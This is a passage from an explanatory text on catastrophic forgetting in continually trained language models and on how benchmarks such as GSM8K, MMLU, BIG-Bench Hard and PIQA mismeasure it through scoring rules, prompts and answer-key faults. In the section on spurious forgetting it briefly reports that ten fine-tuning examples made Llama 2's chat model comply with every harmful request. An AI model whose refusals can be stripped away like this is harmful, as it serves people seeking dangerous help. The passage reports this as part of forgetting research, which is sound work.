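5. Each class raises 7 × $2 = $14.
6. The nine classes raise 9 × $14 = $126.

The marking program checks only the final number, so a mostly correct solution with a wrong answer scores zero, the same as nonsense. For example, a model that overlooks the art room in step 2 answers $144, one that works out 315 ÷ 9 as 45 answers $162, and one that forgets the last multiplication answers $14.

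Cobbe and colleagues give an example in which Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters correctly wrote that five times Brad's share is 100, but then gave Brad's share as 25 and concluded that Jeff gets all 100 dollars. The marking can also err in the model's favour, because a solution with faulty reasoning sometimes ends on the right number.

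When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps first. Continual adaptation on data full of one-word answers could therefore greatly lower a model's GSM8K score just by making it less likely to write out its steps.

### How small slips add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability $p$, and a problem has $k$ steps. If success on one step doesn't depend on success on the others, and no slip gets repaired later, the chance of a correct final answer is

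$$P(\text{correct}) = p^k$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right solves about 74% of six-step problems. If adaptation lowers its accuracy per step to 90%, it solves about 53%, so a loss of five points per step becomes a loss of about 20 points on the test.

| Steps in the problem | Solved at 95% per step | Solved at 90% per step | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 9 |
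| 4 | 81% | 66% | 16 |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 20 |
| 8 | 66% | 43% | 23 |

The first row represents a question that depends on recalling one fact. With four options to guess among, as in MMLU, the five-point loss in that row would shrink to less than four points. So if adaptation does the same small damage to every operation the model performs, the damage should show up in GSM8K scores well before it shows up in MMLU scores. GSM8K scores can also fall close to zero because guessing rarely gives the right answer, which is how the Llama 2 model in *TRACE* could end up at 2%.

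A given drop in per-step accuracy lowers the score most for models that are already good. A model that gets 99.5% of its steps right solves 97% of six-step problems, and one that gets 98.5% right solves 91%, so losing one point per step lowers the score by six points. A weak model that gets 60% of its steps right solves under 5% of such problems, so its GSM8K score can hardly fall further.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that slips are independent, which is not quite true. Slips tend to cluster in particular problems, such as those with confusing wording. A model might never slip on nine tenths of the six-step problems and get half the steps right on the remaining tenth. It would get 95% of steps right on average, but it would solve about 90% of the problems instead of 74%. If adaptation then made it get every step wrong on the difficult tenth, its accuracy per step would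 drop to 90%, as in the table, but its score would fall by less than 0.2 points.

Models also correct some of their own errors. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that models like GPT-3 had no mechanism for this, so they seldom recovered once a solution went wrong. Newer models trained to reason at length often check a result and go back. Their accuracy will be higher than $p^k$, and adaptation may lower it by more than the formula predicts if they stop checking.

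A researcher can test whether compounding caused a particular drop on GSM8K by sorting the problems by number of steps, which is easy because every problem comes with a written solution. If the model has started to slip more often, accuracy should fall more on long problems than on short ones, provided the model could solve a fair number of long ones to begin with. If accuracy falls by the same amount on two-step and eight-step problems, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in how the model writes its final answer.

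Compounding magnifies a loss, but the size of the original loss depends on the training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, used LoRA to adapt the same model separately to each of the eight *TRACE* tasks. The drop on GSM8K varied markedly with the task.

### Errors in GSM8K

After the repairs, Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve a smaller sample, and the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. The researchers took this as the share with serious errors or ambiguities, and said that more might have subtle ones.

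Later checks of the test set give different figures. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 test problems at random and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. It corrected 11 wrong answers and removed nine ambiguous questions, about 2% in all. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gave 300 of the questions to several leading models and reviewed every question that at least one model got wrong. It found one wrong answer and 26 badly written questions, or 9% of the sample, though its introduction gives 5%. One faulty problem has ten cow stalls at the start and twenty by the end.

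Both checks suggest that wrong answers in the key are rare, at around 1% or less. They differ mostly over ambiguously worded questions. The first check misses an ambiguous question if o3 interprets it as the problem's writer did, while the second used more models and so had more chances of a different interpretation. Both figures are minimums, since neither check can catch a faulty question on which every model agrees with the key.

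Each check produced a cleaned version, one with 991 questions and the other with 274. Vendrow and colleagues call theirs a "platinum" benchmark, meaning that a perfect score should be possible. Across the models they tested, the average number of errors fell from 10.1 on the original 300 questions to 5.2 on the cleaned 274. The removed questions account for only about five errors per model, so the models gave the answer in the key to roughly four in five of them. Adaptation could change how a model interprets a sloppy sentence without affecting its arithmetic, and a few points of the GSM8K score depend on such sentences.

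Faulty questions matter most for strong starting models, where they cause about half of the few errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got only seven of the 274 cleaned questions wrong, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their GPT-3 results that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve even 80% of the test set. For weaker models, the faults shrink a measured fall only slightly, as on MMLU. The cleaned set is also coarser, since each question is worth 0.36 points, against 0.08 in the full test.

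### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-bench has 204 tasks, contributed by 450 people at 132 institutions (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them to form BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), they dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, no human scores, or a form of marking other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

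They then took a random sample of up to 250 questions from each task. Two of the tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in three versions of increasing length with 250 questions each, so there are 27 files. Three tasks have fewer than 250 questions: causal judgement has 187, snarks (spotting sarcasm) 178, and penguins in a table 146. The total is 6,511 questions.

Three examples give an idea of the range.

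**Tracking shuffled objects.** Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. The task is to say which ball Bob has now. The answer is yellow, and the only way to find it is to follow each swap. Longer versions have more people, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong, much as in GSM8K.

In **ruin names**, the model picks the one-letter change that turns the name of a band, artist or film into a joke, with no steps to carry out. For the rock band Whitesnake, the answer is "whitesnape", which is funny only to someone who knows the Harry Potter character Snape.

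In the **causal judgement** task, the model reads a short story and predicts how a typical person would judge it. In one story, Frank wants to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips, the shot goes wild, and the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The question is whether Frank shot him intentionally, and according to the answer key, most people would say no.

The human baseline is the average score of the people who tried each task for BIG-bench, so it is well below a perfect score. "Hard" also meant hard for the models of 2022. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat people on 17 of the 23 tasks. By early 2025, the strongest models had passed 90% overall. Studies of forgetting often use much smaller models, whose BBH scores still have plenty of room to rise or fall.

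### With and without written working

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models were failing these tasks because they had to answer at once. They compared an answer-only prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt, which shows three solved examples with the reasoning written out. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), a report on a later model.

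The gain depends heavily on the model. The table combines scores from *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024), which prompted models to reason step by step without solved examples, and *UL2* (2022). The two papers used different prompts, so it is safer to compare across a row than down a column.

| Model | Answer only | With written working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 75% | Zhou and colleagues |
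| PaLM 2-L | 56% | 60% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 57.9% | 66.3% | *UL2* |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 47.5% | 44.9% | *UL2* |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 45.9% | 42.7% | *UL2* |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion | 45.3% | 41.4% | *UL2* |

The three smaller models did worse when they wrote out their working. This may be partly because a model that often makes mistakes has more chances to make one when it writes more steps. Suppose a company adapts a 20-billion-parameter model and reports a steady BBH score. The score could come from answer-only prompts, which give a model of that size its best results but are a weak test of whether it can still work through a problem. Running both kinds of prompt before and after adaptation would show changes in each ability separately. If only the score with working falls, the model has probably lost some skill in carrying out steps.

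Schaeffer and colleagues looked at Codex task by task and found that its high average with a chain of thought came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. The improvement on the language tasks was mediocre, and on some of them the score went down.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rewrote the solved examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were right. One example simplifies a logical expression by citing the rule that English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex did almost as well with these examples as with sound ones, and better than with no reasoning. The examples may help mainly by showing the model what kind of text to write, so a model could benefit from them without following their logic. They tested only Codex, so this could be less true of other models.

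While preparing this experiment, they discovered that the original prompts contained mistakes in at least three tasks. In the example for multi-step arithmetic, −41 changes to −61 without explanation, and the product of −61 and −3 is then given as 123, which would be correct for −41. Suzgun's team confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. Two versions of the prompts may therefore be in circulation, so a researcher should use the same version before and after adaptation.

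Some set-ups don't have the model write out its working. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025, turned the BBH tasks into multiple choice and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Four of the tasks, including word sorting and multi-step arithmetic, lack results for some models on the leaderboard.

### One total for unlike skills

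A BBH score averages logic puzzles, humour, grammar, film taste and arithmetic. Kearns used the leaderboard's results for 4,395 models to measure how strongly scores on 19 of the tasks are correlated. Rank correlation is 1 when two tasks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.93, between "penguins in a table" and reasoning about coloured objects, which both involve looking up properties in a list. The lowest was 0.11, between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

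The average correlation over all pairs of tasks was 0.64, so the total score is meaningful. Part of that correlation arises because bigger models tend to do better at everything. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average dropped to 0.48 and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. These correlations are across different models, and the tasks might be more or less closely correlated when a single model goes through adaptation.

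If scores rise on some tasks and fall on others, the average may not change. For example, suppose a model scores 70% on all 23 tasks and is then trained on program code. It gains 12 points on four algorithmic tasks and loses 8 points on six language tasks. The gains and losses both total 48 points, so the average is still 70%, and a paper that reported only the average would show neither change.

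Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, objected to plain averages for a similar reason and used the harmonic mean for their harder successor to BBH. The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, so a very low score on any task pulls it down sharply. It would not help much in the example, where it falls only from 70% to 69.4%, but it does reveal a collapse on a single task. If one task falls from 70% to 5% and the other 22 each gain about three points, the plain average stays at 70% while the harmonic mean drops to 46%. To show smaller losses, a report needs to include the individual task scores.

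Papers calculate the plain average in different ways. Zhou and colleagues average over 23 tasks, *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) averages over the 27 files, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) pools all 6,511 questions. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects make up 9% of the first average, 22% of the second and 23% of the third. If a model loses 20 points on those two tasks and nothing elsewhere, its BBH score falls by 1.7, 4.4 or 4.6 points respectively.

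Scores on individual tasks are noisy because most tasks have only 250 questions. Each question is worth 0.4 points, so a four-point drop means ten questions. Models change some of their answers after any further training, often for reasons unrelated to ability. If 40 of 250 answers flip, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the task score will typically move by about 2.5 points. The same rate of flipping moves the pooled total by only about half a point. Across 23 tasks, chance alone will usually make at least one appear to drop by four points or more. A drop on a single task is therefore weak evidence of lost ability unless related tasks also fall or the drop recurs in a second run.

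### Faults in BIG-Bench Hard

Vendrow and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of three BBH tasks. They found nine faulty questions in object counting and none in logical deduction or navigate, where the model follows directions and decides whether they lead back to the start. They explain that the numbers are low because programs generated these questions, so the answers follow from the rules.

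They did not check the tasks that depend on knowledge or judgement, and some of those answer keys look doubtful. Kearns prints the first question from each of 19 tasks. One is whether it is plausible that the basketball player Bam Adebayo scored in the Western Conference Finals, and the keyed answer is yes. When Suzgun's team assembled BBH, Adebayo had played only for Miami, which is in the Eastern Conference. The task is presumably meant to test only whether the action belongs to the player's sport, but a model that knows the conferences and answers no is marked wrong. In another question, a chief tells a counselor "that they took the day off", and the model must say who "they" refers to. The keyed answer is the chief, although "ambiguous" is an option and seems a fair answer. A sample of 19 is too small to give an error rate, but keys like these are a reason to read the questions before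 blaming a drop on lost ability.

Guessing also inflates scores. Kazemi and colleagues point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five. Random guessing would earn roughly a quarter of the marks overall, about the same as on MMLU, but half on two-option tasks such as causal judgement and web of lies. On those tasks, as on PIQA, the drop in score is only about half the real loss of ability.

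Some questions also have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model reads drawing commands and names the shape they would produce. Commands that draw a line begin with the letter L, and Kazemi and colleagues noticed that whenever there are exactly three of them, the answer is "triangle". Counting also gives the right answer in the example that Kearns prints, where eight line commands make an octagon, and in one from *Self-Discover*, where seven make a heptagon. A model that could no longer work out how the lines fit together could therefore keep much of its score by counting the letter L.

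## How answers are scored, and when a low score is not lost ability

A model's MMLU score may fall after adaptation because the model knows less, or because it now answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, even though it knows as much as before.

### One question, scored two ways

A question in the style of MMLU might ask which organ makes insulin, with the options A (liver), B (pancreas), C (kidney) and D (spleen). The program puts the question and options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". The model then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

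In probability scoring, the program:

1. looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D and ignores all other tokens,
2. takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer,
3. compares that letter with the answer key.

In generation scoring, the program:

1. picks the next token, usually the most probable one, and adds it to the prompt,
2. repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit,
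3. searches the text for an answer with a fixed extraction rule,
4. compares what it finds with the answer key.

Suppose the company from the earlier example has just trained its model to label clinical notes by medical speciality. The model's probabilities for the next token might then look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Next token | Starting model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 1% |
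| B | 46% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 1% |
| D | 4% | 0.5% |
| "Endocrinology" | 0% | 60% |
| All others together | 33% | 34.5% |

Both methods mark the starting model's answer correct. The adapted model also gets the point under probability scoring, because B is still the most probable of the four letters. Under generation scoring it writes "Endocrinology" and gets no point, because it now responds to the question as if it were another note to label. It still favors the pancreas over the other organs by about as much as before.

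Probability scoring can also overstate a model's ability. In an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model gets the point because the right letter ranks highest of the four, although it would have written "Zygote" if it had generated its own answer.

A variant compares the probabilities of the whole answers, as researchers often do for PIQA. A long answer is a product of many probabilities, so it tends to lose to a short one. Some programs therefore average the logarithms over the $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the option $o$:

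$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Averaging the log-probability over an option's tokens can change which answer the model is scored as choosing. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 10%, and another has four tokens with a probability of 50% each. Without averaging, the short option wins, because the probability of the longer one is 6.25%. With averaging, the long option wins, with a mean log-probability of −0.69 against −2.30.

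### Prompts, templates and extraction rules

Few-shot prompts affect scores under both methods. Five solved examples that each end in a single letter make a letter far more likely as the next token, whether or not the model knows the answer. The examples can therefore hide a change in how the model answers by default, because they restore the format that adaptation removed.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Testing a chat model without the template gives it input unlike anything in its recent training. With the template, the program looks for the answer letter right after the marker for the model's turn. A chat model tends to open its turn with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", so all four letters may have tiny probabilities at that point, and the program then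 compares small differences between them.

A small mismatch between training and test inputs can matter. UnifiedQA, for example, scored several points lower on MMLU because of a missing end-of-text marker. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a special token at the start of every training example in some of their runs, and put the same token before the test prompts when they tested those models.

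Extraction rules fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose the correct answer is "B. Pancreas" and the rule takes the first capital letter from A to D in the reply. A model that writes only "Pancreas" scores zero, because the rule finds no letter. "A gland called the pancreas" is read as A and marked wrong, while "Both the liver and the kidney" is read as B and marked right. Stricter rules, such as accepting only a letter after "the answer is", make fewer false matches but miss more replies.

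GSM8K has no answer options, so a model whose replies have changed form can't be scored by the probabilities it gives to each option. Instead, the scoring program must find a number in the model's text. The results of Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this number will be wrong more often if the model has stopped writing out its working.

### The same model at 64% and at 49%

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the MMLU figures in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, tested eight models with three programs, all using the same MMLU questions and five solved examples. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct letter. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness compared the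 probabilities of whole answers, each with its letter in front. Six of the eight models scored as follows.

| Model | Letters compared | Letter generated | Whole answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

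LLaMA 65B leads in the first two columns but trails Falcon 40B in the third. The harness also used a different prompt, which left out the opening line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. But HELM's prompt also differed a little from the original, and its scores were still within 2.4 points of the original's on all eight models, so the gap probably comes mainly from the harness comparing whole answers. The harness's maintainers have since changed its MMLU scoring to match the original.

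The scoring method also affects how large a loss appears to be. LLaMA 65B scores 28.5 points more than LLaMA 7B when the program compares letters, but 14.6 points more when it compares whole answers. If adaptation reduced the large model to the level of the small one, the measured loss would be about twice as large with the first method as with the second.

For weak models the order reverses. GPT-NeoX 20B scores barely above chance when the program compares letters, but eight points above chance when it compares whole answers. So a model can have some relevant knowledge, or at least some sense of which answer sounds right, without being able to connect it to a letter.

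Since then, developers have tried to make such differences visible. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) is a leaderboard that uses one standard prompt and publishes every raw prompt and prediction, so readers can check whether a low score came from wrong answer letters or missing ones. Evaluation programs still differ, though. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares several that run GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test of advanced science. OpenAI's program sends no system prompt and by default uses a temperature of 1.0, which lets the model choose less probable tokens fairly often. Groq's begins with a line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant and uses a temperature of 0.5.

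Epoch AI found that the scores developers reported on GPQA-Diamond matched those of independent runs. Strong recent models reliably end with a letter when the prompt tells them to, so details of the evaluation set-up may matter less for them. A model partway through an adaptation stream may have lost that reliability, so evaluation programs that agree on the starting model may not agree on the adapted one.

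### From 46.8 to 3.68

Ren and colleagues (2024) report an extreme example. They used LoRA to adapt the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to eight tasks, with 5,000 training examples for each. In order, the tasks were labelling opinions in Chinese, labelling statements about monetary policy, summarising meetings, answering science questions, solving mathematics problems, simplifying German text, and answering multiple-choice questions on medicine (in English) and on law (in Chinese). They also trained one model on all eight tasks at once.

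| Benchmark | Starting model | Eight tasks in sequence | Eight tasks at once | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.8% | 3.68% | 13.97% | 25% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.2% | 28.82% | 31.92% | about 25% |
| PIQA | 78.3% | 58.49% | 52.99% | 50% |

A model that had forgotten everything in MMLU but still replied with a letter would score about 25%, even if it always chose the same letter. To score 3.68% while giving a usable letter every time, it would have to know many of the right answers and avoid them. It is much more likely that most of its replies contained no letter the program could find. If the letters it did give were right at least a quarter of the time, at most about 15% of its replies were usable.

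The results for single subjects fit this. The model scored exactly zero in 12 of the 57 subjects and beat 25% only in International Law. On Moral Scenarios, three models that Ren and colleagues had trained by different methods all scored exactly 24.25%, probably because each answered every question with the same letter.

The model trained on all eight tasks at once also finished below chance on MMLU, so the order of the tasks can't be the whole cause. The sequentially trained model's low score is more surprising because the last two tasks in its sequence were also four-option questions. Right after training on the Chinese law questions, it got 29.6% of them right, so it could still give usable answers to a familiar kind of prompt. Ren and colleagues print none of its replies to MMLU, so we don't know what it wrote.

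It is also unclear whether Ren and colleagues scored the starting model in the same way. Their detailed results list generation scoring for every trained model but have no column for the starting model. Its three scores have one decimal place, while the others mostly have two, so they may have come from another source. A different scoring method might not have changed the baseline much, since generating a letter and comparing the letters' probabilities gave nearly the same results for all eight of Hugging Face's models. The two methods should differ most for the adapted model, which Ren and colleagues did not score by probability.

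The PIQA result is harder to interpret because the score stayed above chance. By the formula in the PIQA section, the share of questions the model knew fell from about 57% to 17% if every reply was usable. If a fifth of the replies were unusable, the model got 73% of the rest right, and the share it knew would be about 46%. The published figures are consistent with either a collapse or a moderate loss.

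Scores fell least on BIG-Bench Hard, but some of its tasks show the same signs as MMLU. On the formal fallacies task, which asks whether an argument is valid or invalid, the adapted model scored 15.6%, while guessing would score 50%.

Ren and colleagues introduced I-LoRA, which keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the LoRA matrices to preserve older skills. It did better than ordinary sequential training on the eight tasks. On MMLU it scored 15.77% and sequential training scored 3.68%, but both scores are below chance, so the difference may mostly reflect how often each model gave a usable letter.

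### When probability scoring doesn't help

Zhang and colleagues also got broken output, but they checked the score in a second way that broken output doesn't affect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on streams of 100 short tasks that required memorising answers to questions. The first stream, Symbol-QA, paired random six-character strings with random four-character strings. The second used invented facts about fictional things, and the third used real questions that the model had failed to answer before training.

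They then scored GSM8K and two other mathematics tests on the text the model generated. For multiple choice, they used MMLU-Redux, the rechecked version of MMLU, and compared the probabilities the model gave the four answer letters after two solved examples. This gave every question an answer, whatever the model would have written.

After the model was trained on Symbol-QA, some of its GSM8K replies repeated fragments of the training format and contained no mathematics. Output format can't explain all of the loss, though, because the MMLU-Redux score also fell, from 68.7% to about the 25% chance level. The average score over MMLU-Redux and the three mathematics tests was under 8%. MMLU-Redux accounts for more than six points of that, so the mathematics tests must have averaged around 2%.

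The damage was smaller after the other two streams, at least with O-LoRA, a method that stores a separate LoRA for each task and discourages overlap between them. The MMLU-Redux score was 45.8% after the fictional facts and 52.0% after the real questions. Corrected for guessing, these scores imply that the model kept about half and about three fifths of what it had known before. The published averages imply that scores on the three mathematics tests fell from about 70% to 21% in both cases. Errors that compound over several steps could explain the larger fall in mathematics, as could answers in the wrong format.

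A score near 25% under probability scoring does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Probability scoring rules out a failure of extraction, but a model that always prefers the letter C will also score near 25%. GPT-NeoX appeared to be guessing when Hugging Face compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but it scored higher when they compared whole answers. Zhang and colleagues did not try whole-answer scoring on their adapted models, and they note that performance can still depend on the prompt.

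They did not measure any recovery. Removing O-LoRA's additions restores the starting model, as with any LoRA kept separate from the original weights. This would happen even if the additions had ruined every ability, so it does not test whether an ability survives in the adapted model.

### Forgetting that reverses

Other experiments did restore abilities. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as birthday, university and employer. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people, until it answered almost perfectly. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

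Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of a stage that lasted 62,500. To find out whether the facts had gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions, with one pass through the data, and tested them on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so retraining on one could not teach the model the answers to the other. Even at the end of training on the new people, a copy retrained in this way got 96% of the other half right. (The 10% counts only the first token of each answer, while the 96% requires the whole answer to match, so the recovery was tested more strictly than the loss.)

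Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task, and argue that the first 150 steps mostly undid the alignment. Freezing the model's lower layers, where they found much of the change, raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The effect was weak when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, probably because the model needed only small changes to learn about so few people.

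The same study found similar reversals in realistic models. Training Llama 2's chat version on ten examples that shifted its identity towards obeying every request cut its safety score, the share of harmful requests it resisted, from 100% to zero. Training it to refuse ten harmful requests then brought the score back to about 99%. When a Llama 3 model was trained on the *TRACE* stream, its accuracy on some tasks dropped, sometimes to zero, and rebounded during later training.

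*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, an earlier paper by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, proposed that a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from the prompt. On this view the model still has the old skill but treats the prompt as an instance of the new task, much like the model that labelled the insulin question "Endocrinology". *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha's team for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

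Palit and colleagues worked out how this kind of forgetting can happen. They also invented people, but they split the possible answers, such as cities, into two lists, one for people in group A and one for people in group B. After training a model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about B was mostly unaffected, but recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered without the model seeing those facts again, and then slowly declined.

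One proposed explanation is that the model represents all the questions in similar ways because their wording is similar. When it trains on the new facts (B), it can first learn that the answers come from B's list of cities. Because of the similarity, this also pushes the representations of the old facts (A) in the same direction, so cities on B's list outrank the correct answers about A. The differences between the representations of people in A barely change. At the worst point of the collapse, a simplified version of the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers on A's list for most facts about A.

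Once the model has learned each new fact individually, the general push towards B's list starts to interfere, and training undoes it. Normalization, a standard step that keeps the size of each representation fixed, drives this reversal. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the simplified model, the facts about A never came back. The slow decline comes separately, from small changes to individual facts that keep accumulating. Palit and colleagues regard only this slow decline as catastrophic.

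They then tested the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on real facts it already knew, after fine-tuning it on new ones. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products and their makers, recall kept declining, even after the model had learned every new fact. A product hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the general push stays useful and training never removes it. They caution that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tried only one pretrained model.

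In these two studies, models recovered factual recall, refusal of harmful requests and performance on the tasks in a stream. A multi-step skill such as solving GSM8K problems may be harder to recover, because it depends on many operations working together rather than on finding one stored answer.

### Telling hidden ability from lost ability

A quick test is to score the adapted model again by probability, as Zhang and colleagues did for MMLU-Redux. If the 3.68% that Ren and colleagues reported had risen to 40% under this scoring, the model would still have had most of its knowledge. Counting the replies from which the program extracted no answer is even quicker, and it requires no further run if the researcher has saved the replies. For GSM8K, a researcher can at least read a sample of wrong replies and see whether they contain any working.

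The next step is to change the prompt, such as by adding five solved examples. If that restores a score that had collapsed without them, the model still has the knowledge but had stopped answering in the expected form or had misjudged the task. The starting model should be tested with the same new prompt, since the examples may raise its score too. If both scores rise by ten points, the gap between them is unchanged, so the lack of examples doesn't account for any of it.

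A short period of retraining can uncover abilities that no prompt brings out, but the retraining examples must not teach the ability being tested. This is easy to avoid when testing facts, because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model answer questions about another's. With MMLU, a researcher could retrain on validation questions from half the subjects and test on the other half, which would teach the model to reply with a letter but supply few of the facts it needs. It is harder to avoid with GSM8K, because every practice problem also trains arithmetic. Examples with written reasoning on another subject would be safer, since they could restore the habit of writing out steps without training arithmetic.

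The last test changes the weights directly and needs no new examples. Palit and colleagues took each weight matrix before and after adaptation and calculated the difference, $\Delta W$. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple components ordered by size, and removed only the largest one:

$$W' = W_{\text{start}} + \Delta W - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest component, and the vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ give its direction. In OLMo 2, removing this component restored most of the old facts, including those that had not come back on their own after training on real products. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference, so the recovery didn't come just from shrinking the update. The edited model also lost some of the new facts. But once the new facts were partly learned, it recalled more old facts than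 the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new facts.

A recovery in any of these tests is good evidence that the ability was still there. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that it was lost, because another prompt or a different component of the update might have restored the score.

One could reply that none of this matters to the people who use the model, because an ability they can't elicit is lost to them. The company's customers type ordinary questions; they don't look up letter probabilities, and they can't edit the weights. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line between being able to restore the original model and having general capability with the new training in place. For someone deciding whether to release the adapted model as it stands, the ability users get is what counts.

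But users don't ask for bare letters either. A model that answers "the pancreas" serves them well and can still score zero on MMLU. So the reply supports testing with the kinds of prompts and answers that users will meet, but not treating every collapse in a generation score as lost ability.

Whether the ability is hidden or lost also affects what the company does next. A changed prompt or a short round of further training may be enough to recover a hidden ability. If the ability is lost, the company may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the adaptation with replay, which costs far more.

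## From separate scores to a verdict on forgetting

Suppose the company has checked that the scoring program can still read its adapted model's answers. It must now decide whether the model has forgotten too much, based on a list of changes such as GSM8K down by 20 points, BIG-Bench Hard down by 10 and PIQA up by a fraction of a point. Researchers often condense such a list into one number, and how they do so can affect which of two training methods looks safer.

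### General Ability Delta

One such number comes from *TRACE*, a benchmark Wang and colleagues built in 2023 because earlier streams used simple tasks, some of which chat models had already been trained on. TRACE has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training examples. In order, the model learns to judge attitudes in Chinese social media posts, classify statements about monetary policy, summarise council meetings, complete Python code, answer school science questions, solve two sets of arithmetic problems, and simplify German news articles.

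They trained five chat models on this stream: two versions of Llama 2, two of Vicuna and one of Baichuan 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained each model in three ways: adjusting all the weights, using LoRA, and adjusting all the weights with replay. Before and after training, they tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and PIQA, plus TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages about a given passage) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

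General Ability Delta is the average change over these tests. If $R_{0,i}$ is the starting model's score on test $i$, and $R_{t,i}$ is its score after task $t$, then with $M$ tests

$$\Delta R_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i} - R_{0,i}\right)$$

For the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the changes in points at the end of the stream were as follows.

| Test | Starting score | All weights | LoRA | All weights with replay |
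|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.56 | −0.13 | −4.28 | +0.48 |
| GSM8K | 26.08 | −22.59 | −11.37 | −23.05 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.23 | −10.12 | −6.62 | −3.62 |
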